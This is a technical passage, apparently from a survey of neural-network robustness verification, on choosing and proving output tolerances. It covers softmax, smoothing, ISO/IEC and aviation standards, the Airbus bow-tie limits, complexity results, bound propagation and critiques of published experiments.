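The scores move most at (1.1, 0.1) and at the opposite corner. At both corners the two scores move in the same direction, and softmax cancels the movement they share. The probability moves most at (0.9, 0.1), where one score rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2. The smallest valid tolerance is 0.4 for the scores and 0.085 for the probabilities. An attack that maximizes the change in one will end up at a corner that doesn't maximize the change in the other.

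Multiplying the last layer by ten makes the two measures disagree even more, although the class still changes at exactly the same inputs. The scores at x̂ become 10 and 20, and the smallest valid δ for scores rises from 0.4 to 4, so the network is ten times less stable by this measure. The probability of the second class rises to 0.99995 at x̂ and never falls below 0.9975 in the ball. The smallest valid δ for probabilities therefore drops from 0.085 to 0.0024, which makes the network 35 times more stable by that measure.

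The second verdict is due to saturation. When one score is far ahead of the others, its softmax probability is close to 1 and barely changes as the scores change. If the lead falls from 50 to 20, the probability falls by about two billionths, although another fall of 30 would change the predicted class. Training that penalizes changes in probability can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network overconfident.

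Measuring the spread of the score changes, the largest signed change minus the smallest, removes the effect of a common shift. Changes of 0.4 and 0.2 have a spread of 0.2, and changes of 0.2 and −0.2 have a spread of 0.4, so the spread is largest at the same corner as the change in probability. Multiplying the scores by ten still multiplies the spread by ten.

For classifiers that use randomized smoothing, Brau and colleagues describe a limit on output changes that is the same everywhere on the probit scale. The probit of a probability p is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If the added noise has standard deviation σ, an L2 perturbation of size r moves the probit of a smoothed probability by at most r/σ, whatever the underlying network. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the limit is 0.5, so a probability of 0.5 may fall to 0.31, but a probability of 0.99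 can only fall to 0.966. A constant tolerance on the probit scale therefore allows larger changes in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

### What δ = 10 means

Casadio and colleagues argue for standard robustness with probabilities, but they ran their experiments on scores clamped between −100 and 100, with δ = 10, because Marabou could not handle softmax.

To compare the experiments with the argument, suppose again that a network gives all the probability to 7 and 9, using softmax on two scores. The 7's score then leads the 9's by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of 7. The smallest L∞ change in the scores that shifts this lead by a given amount is half that amount, reached when one score rises and the other falls equally.

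| Probability of a 7 | Change in lead | Smallest L∞ change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 85% → 45% | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 51% → 49% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 51% → 91% | 2.27 | 1.14 |

All four perturbations can change the scores by far less than 10, so a tolerance of 10 might not catch the rise from 51% to 91%, which was the main example of a fault that classification robustness misses.

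The same reasoning gives a general conversion, for any number of classes. If no score moves by more than δ, then ln(p / (1 − p)) moves by at most 2δ for every class. The probability changes most when this quantity goes from −δ to δ, and the change is then

tanh(δ/2)

For δ = 10 this is 0.9999, so the bound on the scores allows almost any change in the probabilities. To guarantee that no probability moves by more than 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.2, a fiftieth of the value in the experiments.

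If nobody applies softmax to the clamped scores, the conversion is irrelevant, and whether δ = 10 is large depends on how widely the scores usually vary, which training determines. The clamp also saturates, so if a raw score falls from 300 to 150, the clamped score stays at 100 and the output distance is zero.

### Combining several outputs

A network with many outputs needs a rule for combining their changes into one distance. A bound on the L∞ distance limits the change in each output separately, which makes sense if each has its own use. L2 suits coordinates of a position, because the straight-line distance between two points does not depend on the orientation of the axes. L1 suits outputs whose changes add up, such as the costs of several items in a budget.

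The choice of distance matters more as the number of outputs grows. For m outputs, the L1 distance can be up to m times the L∞ distance, and the L2 distance up to √m times. Suppose an image classifier has 1,000 classes, of which 100 are breeds of dog, and the L∞ distance between its output probabilities may be at most δ = 0.01. A perturbation may then raise each breed from 0 to 0.01 and lower 100 other classes from 0.01 to 0. Each change is within the bound, but the probability that the image contains a dog rises from 0 to 1. Applying the same δ to the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance between two probability distributions, rules this out, because that distance equals the largest change in the probability of any group of classes.

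Outputs with different units need weights before their changes can be combined into one distance. One way is to divide each output's change by its tolerance and require every result to be at most 1. The property is then standard robustness with δ = 1 and a weighted L∞ distance.

### Where a tolerance can come from

Some fields already have a tolerance. If engineers accept a gauge that reads up to 2% too high or too low, they can use that 2% as a starting point for a network that replaces the gauge. This tolerance covers the total error, so they first have to subtract the network's error at x̂. In the cruise-control example, this left 0.067 for perturbations.

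The component that receives the output can also determine δ. If it changes its result by at most K for each unit of change in the network's output, and its result may change by at most D, then

δ = D / K

is small enough. Suppose a braking controller changes its command by at most 0.5 m/s² for each metre of change in the estimated distance, and a change of 0.2 m/s² is harmless. Then δ = 0.4 metres. If several components follow one another, their factors multiply. When the calculation that follows consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, it is better to add it to the network as extra layers and bound the final result directly, since separate bounds ignore changes that cancel.

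This method fails if the next component makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the maintenance rule is to replace a part once its estimated remaining life falls below 50 flights. If the estimate is 50.5, a drop of 1 flight changes the decision. With a tolerance of δ, the decision is certain to stay the same only for parts whose estimates are more than δ from the threshold. A person has to review the other parts, so δ determines how many reviews are needed.

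### A lower limit set by the task

A small δ looks safer, but it can force the network to be wrong. Let g(x) be the right answer for input x. Suppose that g differs by γ between x̂ and some other input x in the ball, and that the network's error is at most e at both. By the triangle inequality,

γ = ‖g(x) − g(x̂)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ + ‖f(x̂) − g(x̂)‖ ≤ e + δ + e

so δ cannot be below γ − 2e.

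For example, suppose the right estimate of remaining life differs by 12 flights between x̂ and another input in the ball, and the network is never off by more than 3. Then δ has to be at least 6. If δ is 5, every network that satisfies the property must be wrong by at least 3.5 flights at one of the two inputs.

A large enough δ adds nothing. If γ is the largest change in the right answer anywhere in the ball and the error is at most e throughout, the same inequality with f and g exchanged shows that the output moves by at most γ + 2e, which is 18 flights in the example. Accuracy alone therefore guarantees any bound δ above 18, and it rules out any below 6. However, e is usually unknown for the whole ball, which is one reason to prove standard robustness instead of relying on accuracy.

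The value of γ depends on which inputs lie in the ball, whatever caused the perturbation. Sensor noise doesn't wear out a bearing, but γ can still be above zero for it because the network receives only the reading. A noisy reading from a good bearing can be identical to an exact reading from a worn one, and the network has to give both the same answer. If γ is too large for the intended use, the remedy is a better sensor or additional inputs, because retraining cannot separate two identical readings.

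### What the standards require

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose Part 2 covers mathematical proofs, distinguishes stability, the extent to which the output remains the same when the input changes, from sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. A classifier meets the stability criterion if its decision stays the same for every input in a stated domain. A sensitivity criterion usually sets a threshold for how much the output may vary over a stated range of inputs, and the standard describes it as especially suitable for regression. If the range is the ε-ball and the threshold is δ, the sensitivity criterion is standard robustness.

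A note to the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts the definition, and "less" should presumably be "more".

ISO/IEC requires a sensitivity criterion to state its domain and threshold, but the clause does not explain how to choose the threshold. For stability, it calls for prior information about the expected output, which can come from the developer, a simulation or a solver. It also treats stability as irrelevant for chaotic systems, except for comparing networks. The lower limit on δ explains this exception for chaotic systems, because the right answer can change greatly within a tiny ball, so γ is large and any δ that allows accurate outputs is too large to be useful.

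ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of Part 3 on statistical methods, goes further. It describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when inputs vary. It requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing knowledge, and to justify them in writing. Many of these thresholds apply to a whole test, such as the share of cases that may fail. A developer who uses standard robustness in such a test needs both a tolerance δ for each input and a limit on how many inputs may violate it.

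The draft also allows developers who set no threshold at the start to derive one later from a baseline performance evaluation. This is practical, but it would be circular for δ, because a tolerance based on how far the outputs already move reflects the network's current behavior rather than how much movement is harmless.

### Definitions in aviation

Aviation engineers use the same words differently. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the aerospace company Collins, lists three things to check in a trained network. Generalization concerns new inputs between the training points. Stability concerns whether small disturbances around the training points can cause large output deviations. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

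| Source | Term closest to standard robustness | What "stability" means there |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Part 2 | sensitivity below a threshold | the output remains the same |
| ISO/IEC, draft Part 3 | sensitivity | the output is invariant |
| Cofer | stability | small disturbances don't cause large output deviations |

A supplier who promises "stability" may mean that the output won't change or that any change will be bounded. *MLEAP*, a research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had to define its terms first because definitions vary between documents. It notes that EASA's concept of robustness includes rare, extreme and adversarial inputs, which other documents, such as the ISO/IEC standards, may treat differently.

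Under EASA's approach to certification, engineers would choose δ before training the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped development process that EASA worked out with Daedalean, a company that builds flight-control software. Engineers first derive the network's requirements, which would include the tolerance δ, from those of the larger system. They then collect data and train the network, and later verify it on the hardware that will run it.

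In their ForMuLA report of April 2023, EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a real case, a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The estimates support maintenance on the ground, so a tolerance can be stated in terms of maintenance planning. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project produced concrete evidence that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

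### Airbus and the bow tie

The most explicit tolerance in this literature comes from Airbus. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines surrogate networks, which replace slow engineering simulations. Each network takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses in its structure. Maintenance planners could use such predictions to work out each aircraft's fatigue instead of assuming the worst for the whole fleet.

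The property allows each load to change by up to 5% of its own value. For each predicted stress it sets a lower and an upper limit on the change:

- if the prediction at the reference input is between −10 and 10, the stress may move by up to 1 in either direction;
- otherwise it may move by up to 5% of the prediction.

The limits form a bow tie when plotted against the prediction. The knot in the middle is necessary because a purely relative tolerance shrinks to nothing near zero. For example, a 5% tolerance on a predicted stress of 0.2 would be 0.01. The values reflect safety requirements from the structural experts who worked on the maintenance system.

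The tolerance drops by about half at the edge of the knot. A stress of 10 may move by 1, but a stress of 10.1 may move by only 0.505, and the tolerance does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found that violations occur mainly outside the knot and almost never inside it. The drop in tolerance probably explains part of this difference.

The property failed at 442 of 1,000 test points for a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and at 448 for one trained for 500. A point fails if any of its 81 stresses leaves its limits, and some outputs were much more vulnerable than others. The paper concludes that the networks have weaknesses and that looser limits may be worth investigating.

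The lower limit on δ is a reason to take the second conclusion seriously. Suppose a stress is the difference between the effects of two loads, 100 − 80 = 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9. The tolerance is 1, so any network that satisfies the property must be wrong by at least 4 at one of the two points. The figures of 442 and 448 do not distinguish cases like this from real instabilities, but running the original simulation at the counterexamples would.

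### When overestimates and underestimates differ in cost

A distance is symmetric, so standard robustness treats a rise and a fall of the same size in the output alike, even though their consequences often differ. If a network underestimates a stress, fatigue may go unnoticed, whereas an overestimate leads to an unnecessary inspection. If the network predicts remaining life instead, an overestimate is the dangerous error.

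Suppose a network predicts 95 more flights for a component, and a fall of 15 would be acceptable but a rise of more than 3 would not. With δ = 3, the property rejects a harmless fall of 10. With δ = 15, it accepts a dangerous rise of 12. Separate limits solve the problem:

−15 ≤ f(x) − f(x̂) ≤ 3

Setting a separate tolerance for each output makes the property no harder to verify. An L∞ bound already requires an upper and a lower inequality for each output, and separate tolerances change only the constants in those inequalities.

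Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the check for many outputs as a single number. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits for output i, the property holds when

max over i of max(fᵢ(x) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

for every x in the region. Ducoffe also turns the check for one output y into a classification problem with three artificial scores:

- within limits: the smaller of y − l and u − y
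- too low: l − y
- too high: y − u

The first score is highest as long as y lies strictly between its limits. Attack programs written for classifiers can then search for violations in a regression network. This construction reverses Wurm's, which expressed the requirement that the class stay unchanged as standard robustness with δ = 0.

Limits can also depend on the kind of perturbation. In an example from the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC suggests adding a positive phrase to a text and checking that a sentiment classifier's confidence in "positive" rises by any amount, or at least does not fall by more than a threshold. A related property is monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as an input grows. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists it beside robustness as a local property of the Collins networks.

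Separate limits for a rise and a fall in the output depend on which input is the clean one. In a test, x̂ usually comes from a data set and x is a noisy version of it, so the dangerous case for remaining life is a rise from f(x̂) to f(x). In operation, x̂ is the sensor reading and the true state corresponds to some other x in the ball, so the dangerous case is a fall from f(x̂) to f(x), because f(x̂) is then too high. Limits chosen for the test therefore have to be swapped for use in operation. A symmetric δ gives the same protection in both cases, which helps when nobody can say which input is the clean one.

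### Boxes, images and text

For some outputs, such as the rectangle that a face detector returns, comparing numbers one by one makes little sense. If a rectangle of 100 by 100 pixels moves 10 pixels to the right, it still covers most of the face, but a rectangle of 20 by 20 pixels that moves the same distance loses half of it. The L∞ distance between the corner coordinates before and after the move is 10 in both cases. The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the area the two rectangles share to the area they cover together, is 0.18 for the large rectangle and 0.67 for the small one.

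Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, prove bounds for general output distances of this kind. As in randomized smoothing, they run the network on many noisy copies of the input. They then look for the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the results, and use its centre as the new output instead of taking a vote.

To prove the bound, suppose that a ball of radius R around the centre for x̂ contains more than half of the results for every input x in the ε-ball. The smallest ball for x contains at least half of the same results, so the two balls share a point. The smallest ball also has a radius of at most R, so by the triangle inequality the two centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre is too slow for some distances, so the practical version picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound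 from 2R to 3R.

The user fixes ε in advance, and the method returns a δ that it can guarantee. Someone still has to decide whether that δ is acceptable. The guarantee applies to the smoothed network, not the original one, and holds with 99% probability because it relies on samples.

Kumar and Goldstein tested a face detector with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They report typical bounds below 0.2 in Jaccard distance at the better of two noise settings, which means that the rectangles for the original and perturbed images share at least 80% of their combined area. Certifying one example took one to three minutes.

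The proof relies on symmetry and the triangle inequality. For an asymmetric distance, the paper suggests taking the sum or the maximum of the two directions, but this removes the asymmetry, which was the reason for using such a distance. In the example with limits of 15 and 3 flights, the maximum gives a limit of 3 in both directions and the sum gives 2.5. The proof still works if the triangle inequality holds only approximately, but the bound is weaker. For example, a perceptual distance, which compares the features that another network extracts from two images, can violate the inequality by a factor of 2, and the bound then rises from 3R to 10R.

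The distance may also be zero for two different outputs, so it is important to know which differences it ignores. Kumar and Goldstein's total variation distance for images subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. (It is unrelated to the total variation distance between probability distributions.) Brightening every pixel equally gives a distance of zero. On a 28 by 28 image, removing a white square of 3 by 3 pixels from a black background gives a distance of 12, out of a possible 1,458. Adding a chequerboard pattern with a contrast of 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives about 14.6. Attacks on medical image reconstruction can hide tumours, and such a change could stay within a bound on this distance that the faint pattern exceeds.

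Text raises the same difficulty. One test case in EASA's *MLEAP* project involves transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. That target allows one wrong word in a ten-word instruction, and that word may be the altitude. A tolerance on the number of changed words would allow the same error, so a useful distance would have to give altitudes and headings far more weight than greetings.

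More recent methods for numerical outputs set the tolerance first. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) fixes an acceptable output change and computes the largest L2 radius within which a smoothed network's output is guaranteed to change by no more than that amount. The calculation uses summary statistics of the original network's output under noise, such as its mean and variance.

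Averaging noisy outputs can produce an answer that the network would never give. If half of the samples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average steers straight into it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the output space into groups and averages within a group, after discarding outliers. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the prediction for a perturbed input lies in a chosen region. Because the guarantee covers a region rather than a distance, the region could extend further on the harmless side of the original prediction than on the dangerous side.

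## Training for the property and proving it

Under the L∞ distance, standard robustness for m outputs is a set of 2m linear inequalities, and the failure of any one breaks it. Because a query describes the unwanted behaviour, it lists 2m alternatives:

f₁(x) > f₁(x̂) + δ, or f₁(x) < f₁(x̂) − δ, or f₂(x) > f₂(x̂) + δ, and so on

A classifier with ten classes has 20 alternatives. If its inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, the ball adds 1,568 limits, two for each pixel. The verifier can check the alternatives one at a time, and it proves the property by ruling out all of them.

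An L1 output distance needs a few extra layers. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), these layers can compute the sum of the absolute deviations, and the query then has a single inequality.

Lipschitz robustness takes more work, because the permitted change depends on x. Output i rises too fast if, for every input entry j,

fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̂) > L(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) and fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̂) > −L(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)

These inequalities are linear too, but they mix inputs with outputs, which the older VNN-LIB format did not allow. One benchmark set described by Ladner and colleagues avoids a similar limit by using extra connections to copy the inputs to the output layer.

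### Turning the tolerance into a class

Many verification tools expect a classifier and a class that must win. Wurm shows how to put standard robustness into this form by adding a layer with 2m + 1 outputs:

f₁(x) − f₁(x̂), …, fₘ(x) − fₘ(x̂), f₁(x̂) − f₁(x), …, fₘ(x̂) − fₘ(x), δ

The extended network's last output is the constant δ, and its other outputs are each deviation and its negative. The constant is the highest score exactly where no deviation exceeds δ in absolute value. The original network therefore has standard robustness if and only if the extended network assigns every input in the ball to its last class.

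For the worked example with δ = 0.3, the extended network has five scores.

| Input | Scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | the constant |
| (1.1, 0) | 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | the constant |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.3, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.3 | tie |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.4, 0.2, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3 | the first deviation |

The tie at (1, 0.1) is a change of exactly δ, which the definition permits. A tool that counts ties as misclassifications would wrongly reject this input.

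Wurm again gets f(x̂) from a second copy of the network, but for a ReLU network one can write that value into the biases of the new layer. The definition section described the reverse translation, from an unchanged class to standard robustness with δ = 0. Since both translations are fast, neither question can be much harder to decide than the other. This doesn't make the two properties equivalent for a given network, because each translation changes the network.

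### How hard the question is

Wurm proves that deciding standard robustness under L∞ is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

As evidence that a network lacks standard robustness, Wurm uses a list of each ReLU's state, on or off, and the inequality that fails, rather than a counterexample's coordinates, which might take very many digits to write down. Once these choices are fixed, the network is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether a matching input exists by solving a linear program, which is a system of linear inequalities.

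To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, one can build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has n clauses such as "a or not b or c". It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. Wurm's network has an input for each variable. From an input a between 0 and 1, its early layers compute

2·ReLU(a − ½) for "a is true", and 2·ReLU(½ − a) for "a is false"

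At most one of these numbers is positive. For each clause, the network adds the three matching numbers and caps the sum at 1. Its output is the total over all clauses.

Let every entry of x̂ be ½, so the output there is 0. If some choice satisfies all n clauses, the output is n at a corner of the ball of radius ½ around x̂. If no choice does, at every input at least one clause contributes 0, so the output is at most n − 1. Standard robustness with ε = ½ and δ = n − ½ therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Wurm uses this network for global standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness, but it also works here.

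Any complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which few researchers believe. The networks people want to verify may still be manageable. Three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Wurm proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for purely linear networks, which have no ReLUs. For these networks, the smallest valid tolerance is ε times the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the worked example, both ReLUs stay on inside the ball, so the network acts as a linear one with rows (1, 3) and (2, 0), and the formula gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

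The argument about evidence fails for L2 because the inequalities contain squares, so linear programming no longer applies. Wurm shows that the L2 problem is at least as hard as the L∞ problem, but not that it belongs to co-NP. Wurm uses the same distance for inputs and outputs, and the output distance causes more trouble. An L2 ball of inputs is convex, so once the state of every ReLU is fixed, ordinary optimisation software can search the ball quickly, up to a small numerical error. Outputs that break an L2 bound lie outside a ball, in a region that is not convex. Even for a linear network, finding the largest L2 output change over an L∞ ball of inputs is NP-hard.

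### Quick proofs with loose bounds

Exact answers can take so long that most verifiers first find bounds that are quick to compute but may be too loose. In the worked example, bounding h₁ and h₂ separately gave 0.6 instead of 0.4 because this method doesn't account for both depending on the same two inputs.

Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by writing each bound as a weighted sum of the inputs and substituting the input ranges only at the end. In the ball with ε = 0.1, it recovers the expression x₁ + 3x₂ for the first output, which gives the exact tolerance of 0.4.

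A ReLU that may be on or off needs an approximation. The standard one, which *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes, encloses the function between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope k between 0 and 1. To see what this costs, enlarge the ball in the worked example to ε = 0.6. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ now range from −0.2 to 2.2, so either ReLU may switch off.

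| Method | Tolerance proved for ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Separate limits for h₁ and h₂ | 3.4 |
| Straight lines with k = 1 | 2.5 |
| Straight lines with the best k for each bound | 2.4 |
| True value | 2.4 |

With k = 1, the lower bound on the first output is −1.5, while the true minimum is −1.2. A slope of about 0.46 raises the bound to −1.28, which is close enough that the lower bound no longer determines the tolerance. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes automatically.

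If the bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU is on and one where it is off, and bounds each separately. With 30 undecided ReLUs there could be 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, though good bounds usually settle many of them at once.

### Training on the worst input found

Networks with ordinary training rarely meet a tight bound, so researchers add the bound to the training loss. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a formula into a number that training can reduce. Casadio and colleagues use one called DL2, which turns a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. For standard robustness, DL2 produces the penalty from the definition section, the amount by which the output change exceeds δ.

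The formula covers every allowed perturbation of an input, but the penalty is computed for one perturbed input at a time. Training therefore uses a gradient search, as in adversarial training, to look for a perturbed input that violates the bound. The search can miss the worst input, so the penalty can be zero even when the property is false. A zero penalty on the training examples also doesn't show that the property holds around new ones.

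The search can fail because the penalty is flat wherever the bound holds. In the worked example with δ = 0.3, the penalty is zero on eleven twelfths of the ball, so a search that follows its slope from a random starting point usually won't move. Following the slope of the output distance avoids this, as long as the search doesn't start at x̂, where the distance has its minimum. Casadio and colleagues write their search with the slope of the ordinary classification loss, which leads towards misclassified inputs. These need not be the inputs where the output changes most.

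In another logic, STL, the condition's score is δ − ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖, which is positive when the bound holds. Training to raise this score keeps reducing the output change after it falls below δ, which creates a safety margin. The DL2 penalty has no effect once the bound holds.

Affeldt and colleagues formalised DL2, STL and four older logics in about 9,400 lines of Rocq, and found and corrected errors in earlier work. They use standard robustness as their example, and Rocq can derive a loss from the written property. Their proofs are about the rules for translating a property into a loss, such as whether the score of an "and" rises when one of its parts improves. How to translate "for all" is still an open problem, so the formalisation doesn't certify the search for bad inputs. It also doesn't show that a trained network has the property.

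### Proof rates on clothing and traffic signs

Casadio and colleagues trained networks with several of these penalties and then tried to prove that the networks satisfied the properties. They used two sets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The other set, a reduced version of a German traffic-sign collection, has 12,660 training images, each 48 by 48 pixels.

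The networks for the proofs had one layer of 30 ReLUs, followed by ten scores clamped between −100 and 100. The researchers had cut this layer from 100 ReLUs to make the networks easier to verify with Marabou. For each data set they trained a baseline with the ordinary loss and three networks, each with an added penalty for strong classification robustness (SCR), standard robustness (SR) or Lipschitz robustness (LR). The penalty had a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the ordinary loss. All distances were L∞, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52.

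Marabou then checked three properties, including plain classification robustness (CR), on 200 test images from each set. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Data | Property checked | Baseline | SCR training | SR training | LR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | CR | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing | SR | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Clothing | LR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
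| Traffic signs | CR | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs | SR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Traffic signs | LR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 65.8% figure cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, because each image would count for 0.5 percentage points. Perhaps some queries did not finish. Even so, the differences in the SR rows are far too large to be due to chance.

The paper also reports accuracy, apparently for the larger networks with 100 ReLUs, which the researchers used to test resistance to attacks.

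| Training | Accuracy on clothing (%) | Accuracy on traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| SCR penalty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| SR penalty | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| LR penalty | 86.6 | 93.1 |
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 83.5 |

If the smaller networks behaved similarly, the SR penalty did not reduce accuracy and the LR penalty reduced it only a little. Adversarial training reduced accuracy the most, but it also gave the best defence against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by the LR penalty. The researchers did not run Marabou on an adversarially trained network, so there is no proof rate for the method from which they derived standard robustness.

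### A stronger property or a tighter tolerance?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps in proving a weaker one, and they recommend the LR penalty for proving standard robustness. But with their settings, L = 10 implies δ = 1, so the LR penalty's target bound was ten times as tight as the SR penalty's, and also of a different kind.

The two penalties differ greatly even at the edge of the ball, where a limit on the rate of change has no special role.

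| Output change at distance 0.1 | SR penalty (δ = 10) | LR penalty (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 | 5 | 14 |

At an output change of 8, the SR penalty has no effect, while the LR penalty still has a strong one. A network trained only to stay within 10 at the inputs the search finds can easily exceed 10 at other inputs, whereas one trained to stay within 1 can miss its target and still pass. The tighter tolerance might therefore account for the entire improvement from 65.8% to 100%.

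One could separate the two explanations by comparing the LR penalty at L = 10 with an SR penalty at δ = 1, or by raising L to 100 and keeping δ at 10. The paper reports neither comparison. Its attack results don't settle the question either, because they use the same δ and L. The experiment does support the more modest recommendation to train for a stricter bound than the one to be proved.

A network can also pass by shrinking all its scores, which has little to do with robustness and leaves every predicted class unchanged. A penalty on output changes rewards this. The CR rows help detect it, because rescaling cannot affect them. With SR training on clothing, the SR rate rose from 0.5% to 65.8%, while the CR rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, or from three images to four. We would expect this result if the network had mostly shrunk its scores, but the paper doesn't report the range of the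 scores, which is needed to confirm it. LR training on clothing must have done more than rescale, since it raised the CR rate to 34%.

Standard robustness with δ = 10 can guarantee little about a network's decisions. The traffic-sign network with LR training had standard robustness at 97% of the images but classification robustness at only 4.5%. Misclassified images probably account for a small part of this gap. For most of the rest, the highest score must have been too close to another score for a bound of 10 to guarantee that it stayed highest.

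The rows of zeros for Lipschitz robustness are harder to interpret because the table doesn't separate counterexamples from queries that the verifier could not decide. Casadio and colleagues state that no network satisfied the property for any image, but they also conclude that checking it is not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou. If the zeros do come from counterexamples, LR training failed to produce Lipschitz robustness on any tested image and achieved only the looser property.

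### The gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* applies the method to regression. The steering network has hidden layers of only 6, 4 and 1 ReLUs. The researchers trained it to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 commands from each of nine simulated flights. They trained a second network adversarially. In each round, the program searched for the worst input around each data point, computed the highest rate of change found, and added this rate to the ordinary regression error. Unlike the penalties above, this one has no threshold, so it always favours a flatter function.

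Marabou could not evaluate the same network at two inputs in one query, so for the proofs the researchers put two copies of the network in one file, one for x and one for x̂. As explained earlier, they also replaced the limit on the rate of change with standard robustness with δ = L\*/ε, although a rate of L\* implies δ = L\*ε. Their results are a grid of success rates for four values of ε and four of L\*. The table below rearranges the grid by the tolerance that each cell actually tested.

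| δ = L\*/ε | ε | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | timeout | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timeout | 13.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | timeout | 92.5 |
| 1 or more | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

Success depends much more on δ than on the width of the ball. The adversarial network's success rate is 99.7% at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1. Making the ball a hundred times wider lowers the rate only to 92.5%, while keeping ε at 0.001 and making δ ten times smaller lowers it to 23.9%.

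Ten of the 16 cells have a tolerance of 1 or more, and both networks score 100% in all ten. These cells test almost nothing, because a tolerance of 1 permits practically any command when the paper treats commands from 0.184 to 0.19 as intermediate. It would still be very loose if the outputs had been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the correct conversion, δ = L\*ε, the largest tolerance in the grid would be 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest one tested, which the adversarial network failed at every point. The grid therefore provides no evidence that either network meets the rates of change it lists.

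With δ = 0.1, the ordinary network's rate rises from 96.1% to 98.5% when the ball becomes ten times wider. These figures cannot both be right if they cover the same data points, because a wider ball can only add counterexamples. Some runs probably stopped early, since the paper leaves a cell empty only if the verifier timed out before completing 100 points.

The printed listing of the property subtracts the network's output on the perturbed input from an entry in a list called "trainingOutputs" and requires the result to be at most L\*/ε. Read literally, this limits how far the output may fall below that entry but not how far it may rise above it. If the list holds the original controller's commands, the check also measures the network's error on the training data, like the version with a label discussed in the definition section.

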